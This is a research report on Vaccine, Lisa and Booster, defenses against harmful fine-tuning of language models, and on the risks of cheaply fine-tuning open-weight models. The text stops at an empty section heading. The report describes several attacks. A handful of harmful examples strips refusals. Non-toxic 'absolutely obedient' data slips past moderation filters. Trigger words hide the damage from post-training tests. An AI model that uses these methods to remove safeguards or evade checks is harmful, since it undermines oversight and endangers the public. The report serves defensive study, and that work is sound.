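# Vaccine, Lisa and Booster: defenses against harmful fine-tuning, and why they stop short of downloadable models

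## The argument that easier fine-tuning of downloadable models raises hazard

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model answer harmful requests, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2024, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed three defenses against it, called Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, for companies that fine-tune models for their customers. In December 2023, another group of researchers had described a wider problem in which models that anyone can download become easier to adapt for harmful uses as fine-tuning gets cheaper. The defenses address only part of this problem because they assume that a company controls the training.

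A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long and expensive run over an enormous body of text. Pretraining produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Each example pairs an input with a target answer, and the training adjusts the weights to make the target answers more probable. Developers also use fine-tuning for safety alignment, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A later round of fine-tuning therefore changes the same weights that produce the refusals.

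In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, and the provider runs that later round of training and serves the resulting model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that the customer controls only the data, while the provider controls the training method and its settings and may filter or alter the data. With a downloadable model, also called an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and train and run the model on their own machines, so the user controls the whole process.

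### How little it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned each of two safety-trained models on ten harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a downloadable model from Meta. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. With a hundred examples, Llama's share reached 80.0%. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI and took five weight updates on Llama.

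Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may erase some of the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

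The papers on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster use a similar measure, the harmful score, which is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful questions that a moderation model flags as unsafe. They also report fine-tune accuracy, the model's accuracy on the task the user wanted it to learn. The harmful ratio, written *p*, is the share of the user's data that is harmful, so *p* = 0 for the Alpaca run.

### Cheaper fine-tuning and small groups

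Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that hazard rises as more people become able to fine-tune these models. They treat risk as the product of hazard (how severe and common the sources of harm are), exposure (how open society is to them) and vulnerability (how badly society suffers from them when they occur). Because their claim concerns only hazard, one can accept it and still hope that better defenses will keep total risk down.

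Several lines of research have reduced the resources that fine-tuning needs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, it cut the number of weights to train by a factor of roughly 10,000, with apparently similar results. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, and combining it with LoRA cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. Synthetic data, which is written by another model, could replace expensive specialist datasets, though in 2023 researchers disagreed about its quality.

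Other techniques let people share the cost of training. Decentralized training links machines in many places over slow connections. One method that Chan and colleagues cite took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a modern data center, on a network 100 times slower. People can also merge separately fine-tuned copies of one base model. For example, merging a copy trained in a particular language with a copy trained on a particular task can produce a model that performs the task in that language.

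The paper's central argument is about costs and benefits. It ranks the small non-state groups that already want to carry out a chemical attack by net benefit, which is what an attack is worth to them minus what it costs. Cheaper fine-tuning does not change what an attack is worth, which depends on the groups' motives, but it lowers the cost. A fine-tuned model can coach a group through a procedure, explain research that a layperson could not follow, and spare the group the danger of approaching a human expert. Filling small gaps may be enough, since attacks can fail over minor omissions of method, as those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. Net benefit therefore rises across the ranking and more groups find an attack worthwhile, though the argument does not require that any particular group will act.

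Cheap fine-tuning also helps defenders, and the argument fails if it helps them as much as it helps attackers. Chan and colleagues treat states as the main defenders. To deter a group, a state must find out who did the harm and then punish them. The obstacle to identifying the culprit is usually a lack of sensors in the right places, and jurisdiction impedes punishment when harm crosses borders. States can already afford to build models for processing information, so a lower price matters little to them but a great deal to a group with a few thousand dollars. This reasoning is persuasive about deterrence but less so about protection. Cheap fine-tuning might, for instance, help defenders find software flaws before attackers exploit them, and the paper doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

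The argument also has an acknowledged gap concerning data. Removing refusals takes almost no data, as Qi showed with ten examples, but restoring or adding a dangerous skill takes specialist material, some of which exists only as hands-on know-how. The models of 2023 also did not seem useful for the chemical example, so the argument was always about later models.

Later evidence is mixed. Adam Hadley, who directs the organization Tech Against Terrorism, reported in *CTC Sentinel* (2026) more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack, with links to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general, so it shows demand for such help but is weak evidence about fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) challenges the emphasis on small groups, observing that the largest open models need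 substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This corrects the 2023 picture, but these requirements offer less protection than they seem to, because one capable actor can strip a model's safeguards and pass it on, or, as Hadley suggests, run it as a service for anyone with an account.

### Too many models to oversee

Cost sharing supports a second argument, that capable models may not be checked adequately. If many groups can build such models, those models need to be checked for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, meaning aims or behavior that their makers did not intend. Good checks need expert testers and a lot of time. Decentralized developers may be unable to pay for them or may be anonymous, and an outside body might not keep up with the number of new models. Chan and colleagues call merging models on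 the necessary scale highly speculative.

The supply of modified models has grown anyway, by simpler means. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on resisting the removal of refusals, cites an audit that found over 8,600 open-weight models with modified safety behavior in public repositories, with tens of millions of downloads. That count does not measure how many are dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. The number of modified models is still a problem for regulators. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe the people who modify models as numerous, diverse and rapidly increasing, and expect that regulators will have to require the original developers to limit what later modification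 can do.

Despite this hazard, Chan and colleagues do not call for an end to downloadable models. Academic and independent researchers need to fine-tune models to study how they work and how to make them safer. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. Wide access also keeps states and large corporations from being the only ones with powerful models. Chan and colleagues call for technical work that keeps these benefits: models that resist fine-tuning toward designated harmful tasks, the removal of hazardous knowledge, and safety training that survives later modification. They cite an early proof of concept that made fine-tuning for a chosen harmful task as hard as training from scratch. Safety training that survives later modification is called tamper-resistant, and this report later considers whether anyone has achieved it for downloadable models.

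### Why hosted fine-tuning is different

Chan and colleagues concentrate on downloadable models because users can fine-tune them flexibly and nobody can enforce limits on what they do. Appendix E compares this with the fine-tuning that companies sell for models whose weights they never release. Hosted fine-tuning is easier for a beginner, because the provider supplies the computers and the code. It was also cheap, with OpenAI charging $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But customers cannot change the training method, often do not know what it is, and may lose the model when the provider retires it. The provider can also filter the data and build safeguards into the service. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train them on any data by any method.

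A provider can oversee fine-tuning, but that oversight can fail. Qi and colleagues uploaded a hundred harmful examples, and OpenAI's moderation of fine-tuning data flagged none of them. They also wrote ten examples with no toxic content that taught the model to be "absolutely obedient". Every filter they tried missed them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on them gave worst-grade answers to 87.3% of harmful requests. Testing the model after training can miss the damage as well. One of their fine-tuned models gave worst-grade answers to only 4.2% of plain harmful requests, but to 63.3% when three trigger words followed the request. A provider can reduce the damage by adding safe examples to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed a hundred safe examples into the hundred harmful ones, the share of worst-grade answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%.

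*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) infers from the weakness of hosted services that restricting downloads closes one route but leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. The vulnerability does remain, but a hosted provider whose filter fails can withdraw the model until it installs a better filter, while a developer who has published the weights can do neither. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" for this reason. Vaccine, Lisa and Booster all assume a hosted provider that runs both the safety alignment and the customer's fine-tuning.

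### Whether the capability would spread anyway

A more damaging objection is that if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, small groups will soon train their own models from scratch, and it will hardly matter whether they could have downloaded one. Chan and colleagues reply that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that cost halves every nine months, reaching $1,000 would take 16.6 halvings, or about 12 years. Society could use those years to develop broad-spectrum antivirals or stronger liability rules.

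The nine-month figure comes from computer vision, and progress in language models seems to have been faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold if it halves every nine months. At the sixfold rate, a 100,000-fold reduction takes ln(100,000)/ln(6), or about six and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a further hardware gain of about 1.3-fold a year in computing per dollar, and quotes an older estimate of threefold a year for algorithms. The table repeats the calculation at each rate and adds a column for a group that can spend $100,000.

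| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Years to $1,000 | Years to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Chan and colleagues) | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 3-fold (older estimate for algorithms) | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 7.8-fold (the same, with cheaper hardware) | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 50-fold (Ho and colleagues, top of range) | 2.9 | 1.8 |

These numbers are rough. Ho and colleagues give a range from a 50-fold improvement to none, in which case the cost never falls, and they had too little data to check whether the rate is the same for small and large training runs. On their central estimate, counting from December 2023, the $1,000 model arrives in 2030 instead of 2036 and the $100,000 model in late 2027, so the reply still holds, but with about half the margin.

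The argument has a better basis than that calculation, however, which holds ability fixed at the level of GPT-4 while developers keep publishing stronger weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. Anyone who fine-tunes the newest of them doesn't have to pay for pretraining, so each release again widens the cost gap between fine-tuning a model and building one.

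### What a worst-case test found

The harm a fine-tuned downloadable model could do can be partly measured, and OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They easily reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to near 0%, and its general ability held up.

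In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one in-house test and did worse on the others. On outside tests it performed about as well as o3. It was generally the strongest open model, but usually by a small margin. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuning hardly helped. Gains on professional-level hacking puzzles were within the margin of error, and on simulated networks every model scored 0% unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help toward creating a known threat.

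Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss added little risk over existing open models, but warned that their results were noisy. They had not fine-tuned the rival open models, so they probably understated how dangerous those already were. A real attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss with better data and tools. The release looked tolerable because the model was not capable enough to do much harm, even after fine-tuning had removed its safety alignment.

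That kind of reassurance does not last as models improve. In 2026 researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program and several universities evaluated Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the newsletter *Automated draft from LLL*, a tester spent under $500 and about ten hours to cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its core abilities intact. In July the British and American government AI institutes tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to results published by NIST, the US standards agency. The scores are not exactly comparable with OpenAI's because the networks differ, but K3 was tested as Moonshot served it, before anyone had fine-tuned it for attack.

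Hadley wrote in *CTC Sentinel* that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to remove its own safeguards. OpenAI's paper, by Wallace and colleagues, is a counterexample, though he is right that nobody outside Moonshot could say what K3 would do with its safeguards removed. Wallace and colleagues also warned that even small open models may one day reach the "High" level, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods. They suggested several candidates, including ways to prevent users from tuning a model toward certain tasks, for which they cited Lisa and Booster among other work.

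## How Vaccine, Lisa and Booster work

Vaccine and Booster are alignment-stage defenses. They change the safety alignment, which the provider carries out once, and do not change the customers' fine-tuning runs. Lisa is a fine-tuning-stage defense, so the provider has to apply it to every customer's run.

All three methods change the quantity that training minimizes. Training normally minimizes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the target answers a low probability. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The alignment loss is the loss on the alignment dataset, which pairs harmful questions with safe answers. A model that refuses reliably has a low alignment loss. The harmful loss is the loss on the harmful dataset, which pairs harmful questions with harmful answers.

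### Vaccine: training under a worst-case shift

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) attributes the damage from harmful fine-tuning to a shift in the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that each attention layer produces as the model processes text. The researchers ran the same alignment data through a Llama 2 model before and after fine-tuning and measured the distance between the two sets of embeddings. Both the distance and the alignment loss were larger when the user's data contained more harmful examples. The paper calls this shift harmful embedding drift.

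The drift comes from the change in weights. A layer with weight matrix *W* turns its input *x* into *Wx*. Fine-tuning changes the matrix to *W* + Δ*W*, so the same input now produces *Wx* + Δ*Wx*, and the extra Δ*Wx* is the drift. Safety alignment trained the later layers to turn *Wx* into a refusal, and they may fail to do so when they receive *Wx* + Δ*Wx* instead.

Huang and colleagues conjecture that the drift causes the alignment loss to rise, but their evidence is a correlation. In one run, the drift began to climb at about step 1,000 and the alignment loss at about step 1,500, as expected if the drift were the cause. But both result from the same changes to the weights, so the drift could accompany the rise in loss without causing it.

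Their remedy is to add artificial shifts to the embeddings during safety alignment, so that the model learns to give safe answers in spite of them. Write ε for the shifts to all the layers taken together, *w* for the weights and *L*(*w*, ε) for the alignment loss when the shifts are present. Vaccine minimizes the loss under the worst shift of limited size:

min over *w* of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(*w*, ε) ]

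Here ‖ε‖ is the length of ε as a vector, and ρ is a limit that the provider sets. Searching for the exact worst shift at every training step would take too long, so Huang and colleagues use an approximation. Let *g*ₗ be the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to layer *l*'s embedding. A small shift εₗ to each layer raises the loss by about the sum of the products εₗ·*g*ₗ. Among all shifts of length ρ, this sum is largest for the one that points the same way as the gradient, which gives a closed form:

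εₗ = ρ *g*ₗ / ‖*g*‖

The norm ‖*g*‖ covers the gradients of all the layers together, so ρ sets the combined size of the shifts, and layers to which the loss is more sensitive get larger ones. Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have norms 3 and 4. The combined norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and with ρ = 1 the shifts have sizes 3/5 = 0.6 and 4/5 = 0.8. They raise the loss by about 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Equal shifts with the same combined size, about 0.71 each, would raise it by about 4.95, and shifting only the second layer, by 1, would raise it by about 4.

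Each training step therefore runs a batch of examples through the model twice, each time forward to get the loss and backward to get gradients. The first pass finds the gradients *g*ₗ and leaves the weights unchanged. The second pass adds εₗ to each layer's output, and the provider updates the weights using the gradient of the resulting higher loss. These shifts are added only during alignment, so the finished model runs normally. Latent adversarial training, a concurrent method, solves the same min-max problem, but it finds the shifts in several small steps where Vaccine takes one, and it is used after the harmful fine-tuning.

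The direction of the shift matters, since Huang and colleagues found that no amount of random noise beat the gradient-based shifts on both safety and accuracy. A model that withstands the worst shift of length ρ should also withstand other shifts of that length, as far as the approximation holds, but it has no such protection once fine-tuning moves the embeddings farther than ρ. A larger ρ covers more drift but somewhat reduces accuracy on the user's task. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that shifting all 32 layers protected a model less well than shifting about 20. Its successor to Vaccine, called T-Vaccine, shifts only a random sample of layers, favoring those with large gradients on harmful data.

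### Lisa: alternating between two datasets

Vaccine prepares a model for a limited amount of drift, and a long fine-tuning run can exceed it. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for intervening in the user's run instead. It starts from a simple procedure called Bi-State Optimization, in which the provider trains on alignment data for *K*₁ steps, then on the user's data for *K*₂ steps, and repeats the cycle. The aim is to do well on both by minimizing *f*(*w*) + *u*(*w*), where *f* is the alignment loss and *u* is the loss on the user's data.

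Steps on alignment data use the provider's computing time on every request, so the provider has a reason to take few of them. But the protection weakens as their share of the total falls. In a test with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 46.0 with 500 steps on each dataset, 48.4 with 100 steps on alignment data and 900 on user data, and 51.6 with no alignment steps.

Huang and colleagues describe excess drift as a probable cause of this. Here, drift means the distance between the model's weights at the end of one phase and at the end of the next. During 900 steps on user data, the weights can move far toward values that fit that data, including any harmful examples, and 100 alignment steps may only partly move them back. Of the schedules the researchers measured, 900 alignment steps to 100 user steps produced the least drift and the lowest alignment loss. As with Vaccine, this evidence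 is a correlation.

A model with a single weight *w* shows the effect of the imbalance. Let the alignment loss be ½*w*², which is lowest at 0, and the user loss ½(*w* − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Their sum is lowest at 0.5. Suppose each step moves *w* by a tenth of the gradient, and the provider takes one alignment step for every nine user steps. The weight settles into a cycle that ends each user phase at about 0.94, close to the 1 that training on the user data alone would reach.

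Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", adds a penalty for moving away from the point where the previous phase ended. If *w*ₜ is where the last user phase ended, the alignment phase minimizes

*f*(*w*) + (ρ/2)‖*w* − *w*ₜ‖²

and ends at a new point, *w̃*. The user phase then minimizes

*u*(*w*) + (ρ/2)‖*w* − *w̃*‖²

The added piece is called a proximal term, and ρ sets its strength. This ρ is unrelated to Vaccine's ρ. In the one-weight example, with the same nine-to-one schedule, adding this term with ρ = 4 lowers the end point from 0.94 to about 0.71.

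The effect is clearest when every phase runs to its minimum. Without the proximal term, the weight jumps to 0 in each alignment phase and to 1 in each user phase, so the customer receives a model with weight 1, the same as if there had been no alignment data. With ρ = 4, the alignment phase ends at 4*w*ₜ/5 and the user phase at (1 + 4*w̃*)/5. As the phases repeat, these end points converge to 4/9 and 5/9, or about 0.44 and 0.56, on either side of the joint optimum of 0.5.

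The gap between the two end points is 1/(1 + 2ρ), so a larger ρ narrows it but also slows learning. A model that starts at 0 reaches 0.2 after one full cycle with ρ = 4, and only about 0.01 with ρ = 100. In the extreme case, the weights keep their aligned values, so the model stays safe but learns nothing of the user's task.

Huang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges if ρ is larger than *L*, the smoothness constant of the two losses. Moving the weights by a distance *d* changes the gradient of either loss by at most *L* × *d*. When ρ > *L*, each cycle lowers the quantity *f*(*w̃*) + *u*(*w*) + (ρ/2)‖*w̃* − *w*‖² by at least (ρ − *L*)/2 times the sum of the squared distances that *w̃* and *w* have moved since the previous cycle. Because the losses are bounded below, these movements must shrink to zero. The proof also relies on technical assumptions about the shape of the losses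 and on each phase reaching its minimum, which 100 or 900 training steps do not guarantee.

In the one-weight example, *L* = 1, so ρ = 4 meets the condition. The theorem shows that the sum of gradients ∇*f*(*w̃*) + ∇*u*(*w*) goes to zero, but the two gradients are taken at different points. Jumping between 0 and 1 also makes the sum zero, because each loss is flat at its own minimum. The theorem therefore shows that Lisa settles, but whether it settles near the joint optimum depends on the size of the gap between the two points.

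The measurements are better evidence on that point. When Huang and colleagues computed both gradients at the same weights, their sum shrank toward zero for the larger values of ρ, whereas under plain alternation it fell at first and then grew. The theorem also gives little help in choosing ρ, because *L* is hard to determine for a large language model. The Lisa experiments used ρ = 1 by default, but when the group later compared Lisa with Booster, they searched over four values and chose 0.01.

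### Booster: slowing what harmful data can teach

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) works at the alignment stage, like Vaccine, but adds a harmful dataset. Vaccine uses only alignment data, which Huang and colleagues suspected was not enough to counter an attack. They attribute the damage from an attack mainly to what they call a harmful perturbation, which is one step of training on harmful data.

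Fine-tuning an aligned Llama 2 model on purely harmful data sharply lowered the harmful loss, even on harmful examples the model had not seen, and raised the harmful score. Fine-tuning the aligned model instead on SST2, a set of film-review sentences that the model must label positive or negative, raised the harmful loss slightly and barely affected the harmful score.

This diagnosis nearly restates the problem, since training on harmful answers is almost certain to make them more probable. It also leaves out the damage that harmless data can do, which Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca. Huang and colleagues had already replied in the Vaccine paper that such damage depends on the model and the dataset. That is fair, but SST2 is probably a mild case because its answers are single words. The diagnosis is still useful because it identifies a quantity to measure and reduce, namely how far one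 training step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss.

Booster adds that amount to the alignment loss. With *f* for the alignment loss and *h* for the harmful loss, it minimizes

*f*(*w*) + λ [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − α∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖) ]

The expression inside the second *h* gives the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. Dividing the gradient by its length makes every simulated step the same size, α. The bracket is the drop in harmful loss that the step would cause, and λ sets how much that drop counts.

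Suppose that *h* = ½(*w* − 3)², so that the model is most harmful at *w* = 3, and let α = 0.1. From *w* = 0, the simulated step goes to 0.1 and lowers *h* from 4.5 to 4.205, a drop of 0.295. From *w* = 2.5, it goes to 2.6 and lowers *h* from 0.125 to 0.08, a drop of 0.045. The penalty is smaller at 2.5, even though the model there is much closer to being fully harmful. Booster's extra term penalizes only the drop in the harmful loss, regardless of where the loss starts, so the alignment loss has to keep the model away from *w* = 3.

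Each training step takes three passes:

1. The first pass computes the gradient of the alignment loss, ∇*f*(*w*), on a batch of alignment data.
2. The second computes the gradient of the harmful loss, ∇*h*(*w*), on a batch of harmful data.
3. The third computes the harmful gradient again, on the same harmful batch, at the weights *w*′ that the simulated step would reach.

The provider then returns to the original weights and updates them with the combined gradient ∇*f*(*w*) + λ[∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w*′)].

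This update omits a second-order term. The direction of the simulated step depends on *w*, so an exact derivative would include a term for how the harmful gradient changes as the weights change. Computing that term involves the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and takes a great deal of compute for a model with billions of weights. Huang and colleagues drop the term and treat the direction as fixed. A short expansion suggests that the omission is minor for small α, unless the harmful gradient is close to zero, because the part that remains is proportional to α and the dropped part to α². With a single weight, the direction can only be plus or minus one, so the dropped term is zero.

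The same expansion shows that, for small α, the bracket is roughly α times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster in effect penalizes steepness in the harmful loss. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) derive almost the same update by seeking weights where the harmful loss is flat, so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. Their rule reduces to Booster's when the penalty strength is constant.

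This explains a result that Huang and colleagues call strange. Over 10,000 steps of ordinary safety alignment, the harmful loss rose from 1.582 to 3.920. Under Booster it rose only to 1.736, although the alignment loss fell almost as low as in the ordinary run. The Booster model's harmful loss was therefore lower when harmful fine-tuning began, but it fell slowly. After 2,000 steps, the ordinary model's harmful loss was well below it.

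The one-weight example behaves the same way. With an alignment loss of ½*w*² and the paper's default settings, λ = 5 and α = 0.1, ordinary alignment ends at *w* = 0, while Booster ends at *w* = 0.5. With Booster, the harmful loss starts at 3.125 instead of 4.5, and the first harmful step lowers it by 0.245 instead of 0.295. A quadratic loss flattens only toward its lowest point, so in this example reducing the slope always lowers the starting loss too. A language model's harmful loss could in principle be both flat and high, but Booster's alignment left it close to where it had been before any safety training.

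A concurrent method called TAR maximizes the harmful loss that remains after a simulated attack. Huang and colleagues first tried a similar term, but the harmful loss grew so large that the model collapsed and repeated a single word whatever the prompt. They used the drop in harmful loss instead because it kept the training stable.

### What each method requires

| Method | Data the provider needs | When the provider runs it |
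|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Alignment dataset (2,000 examples in the paper's tests) | Once, during safety alignment |
| Lisa | Alignment dataset (10,000 examples), plus the user's data | During every user's fine-tuning run |
| Booster | Alignment dataset and harmful dataset (5,000 examples each) | Once, during safety alignment |

None of the methods requires the provider to find the harmful examples in a user's upload. All three papers assume harmful and harmless data cannot be reliably separated, which is realistic given how easily Qi and colleagues got past filters. The provider can take the data it needs for the defense from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. Booster needs much less harmful data than the table suggests, since 50 examples protected the model about as well as 5,000, although 20 did not. However, its simulated attacks resemble the attacks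 used to test it because both use data from BeaverTails. Qi and colleagues' examples, which train obedience without toxic content, might push the weights in a direction that Booster never simulated.

Because the methods act on different things, a provider can combine them. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) merged Vaccine and Booster into one procedure, using Vaccine's shifts to protect the embeddings and Booster's penalty to protect the weights. The merged version produced the least harmful text in their test, while Booster alone kept the most refusals. The test used ten prompts and one run per setting, so the difference is only suggestive.

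The alignment-stage defenses also depend on settings that the provider must choose before it knows what any user will ask for. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a poor choice of Vaccine's ρ or Booster's α can cause the defense to fail or make training unstable. In Booster's tests, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best values of λ and α differ between user tasks.

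## What the tests showed in hosted fine-tuning

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested all three defenses on simulated versions of the same service. As the provider, they safety-aligned Llama2-7B, which had no prior safety training. As the customer, they mixed harmful examples from BeaverTails into a dataset for an ordinary task. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on that dataset and computed its harmful score with the BeaverTails moderation model. They used LoRA for both the alignment and the fine-tuning.

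The provider also chose the settings for the customer's run, usually a learning rate of 0.00001, which keeps each training step small, and 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Huang and colleagues explain in their survey that they prefer this rate because the model learns the task well without its harmful score rising much. The low rate therefore made the tests easier for every defense.

Most of the tests used SST2, the film-review task. The others used AGNEWS (sorting news stories by topic), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions with answers from GPT-4). The models had between 2.7 and 9 billion weights, small by 2026 standards. The survey cites a finding that harmful fine-tuning can do more damage to larger models, so these scores may overstate how well the defenses would work on the models providers now sell.

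### What each paper reported for its own method

When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8, the largest reduction Huang and colleagues found across the harmful ratios they tested. At 20%, the reduction shrank to 3.4 points. Vaccine reduced accuracy on the user's task by at most 1.8 points.

The Lisa tests used 5,000 user examples instead of 1,000. Across harmful ratios from 0 to 30%, Lisa lowered the average harmful score from 48.3 to 39.6 and average accuracy by about half a point. Vaccine no longer helped in runs of this size. With 10% harmful data, Huang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 52.7 for Vaccine and 51.6 for ordinary training.

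Booster's reported gain was much larger. In tests with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 0 to 20% were harmful, it lowered the average harmful score from 33.6 to 10.9 and raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

The scores in the three papers are not comparable because the models were not equally safe to begin with. In the Vaccine tests, a model aligned with Vaccine scored 43.8 before any customer had fine-tuned it. In the Lisa tests, a model trained only on alignment data scored 34.0. In the Booster tests, a model with ordinary alignment scored 1.3 even after fine-tuning on harmless reviews. The alignment data probably explains the difference, since the Booster tests used a version of BeaverTails to which another group had added refusals. The first two papers measured how much worse an already unsafe model became, so the Booster paper gives the more useful comparison.

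### The three defenses compared

The Booster paper ran all three methods on 1,000 SST2 examples. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Harmful ratio | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 39.1 | 25.5 |

Booster was clearly the best here, and it did not reduce accuracy. At a 10% ratio, all four models labeled between 92% and 94% of reviews correctly. Booster also worked on two newer models, lowering the score from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B.

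The ranking changed on AlpacaEval, the task closest to what a general assistant does. Lisa's harmfulness score was 14.3, compared with 40.7 with no defense. Booster barely helped, at 36.7, and Vaccine was slightly worse than no defense, at 43.4. This may be because Huang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on this task and only 20 on the others, and only Lisa stays active during fine-tuning. But Lisa also made the model less helpful, with a helpfulness score of 41.4, compared with 45.7 for ordinary training.

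A provider can use both kinds of defense. On GSM8K with 20% harmful data, Lisa alone had a harmful score of 14.9 and Booster alone 17.3, but a model aligned with Booster and then fine-tuned with Lisa had a score of 1.8. The combined model solved 13.3% of the mathematics problems, compared with 17.7% for Booster alone and 11.4% for Lisa alone. The combination gave the best result in any of the three papers, though it was tested on only one task.

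### How the protection wears off

Huang and colleagues also held the harmful ratio at 10% and varied the size of the customer's dataset.

| User examples | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 33.5 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 51.5 | 50.9 |

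Vaccine was nearly as good as Booster when the fine-tuning dataset had 500 examples. With 2,500 examples, Vaccine was nearly useless and Booster had lost its lead over Lisa. That is not a large dataset for a paying customer, and only 250 of the examples were harmful.

A larger dataset means both more harmful examples and more training steps. Comparing the two tables helps separate these effects. A run with 1,000 examples at a 20% ratio and a run with 2,000 examples at 10% both contain 200 harmful examples, and the model sees each of them 20 times. The second run has twice as many steps because it includes more harmless reviews. Its harmful score was higher in every column, including 33.6 versus 25.5 for Booster and 74.0 versus 61.7 with no defense. Longer training therefore seems to do damage even when the additional data is harmless. A provider can cap the length of a run, but only when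 it controls the training.

Booster's results depend heavily on λ, the weight of its penalty, and on the step size α. The harmful score was 8.3 at the default λ = 5 and fell to 5.2 at λ = 20, but it rose to 23.4 at λ = 50 and 77.2 at λ = 100, more than twice the score with no defense. Accuracy on SST2 stayed above 92% at λ = 100, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would not notice that the defense had made the model more harmful.

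Vaccine and Lisa respond more gradually. Raising Vaccine's ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Raising Lisa's own ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0 to 36.3 and accuracy by about one point.

### Learning rate and number of epochs

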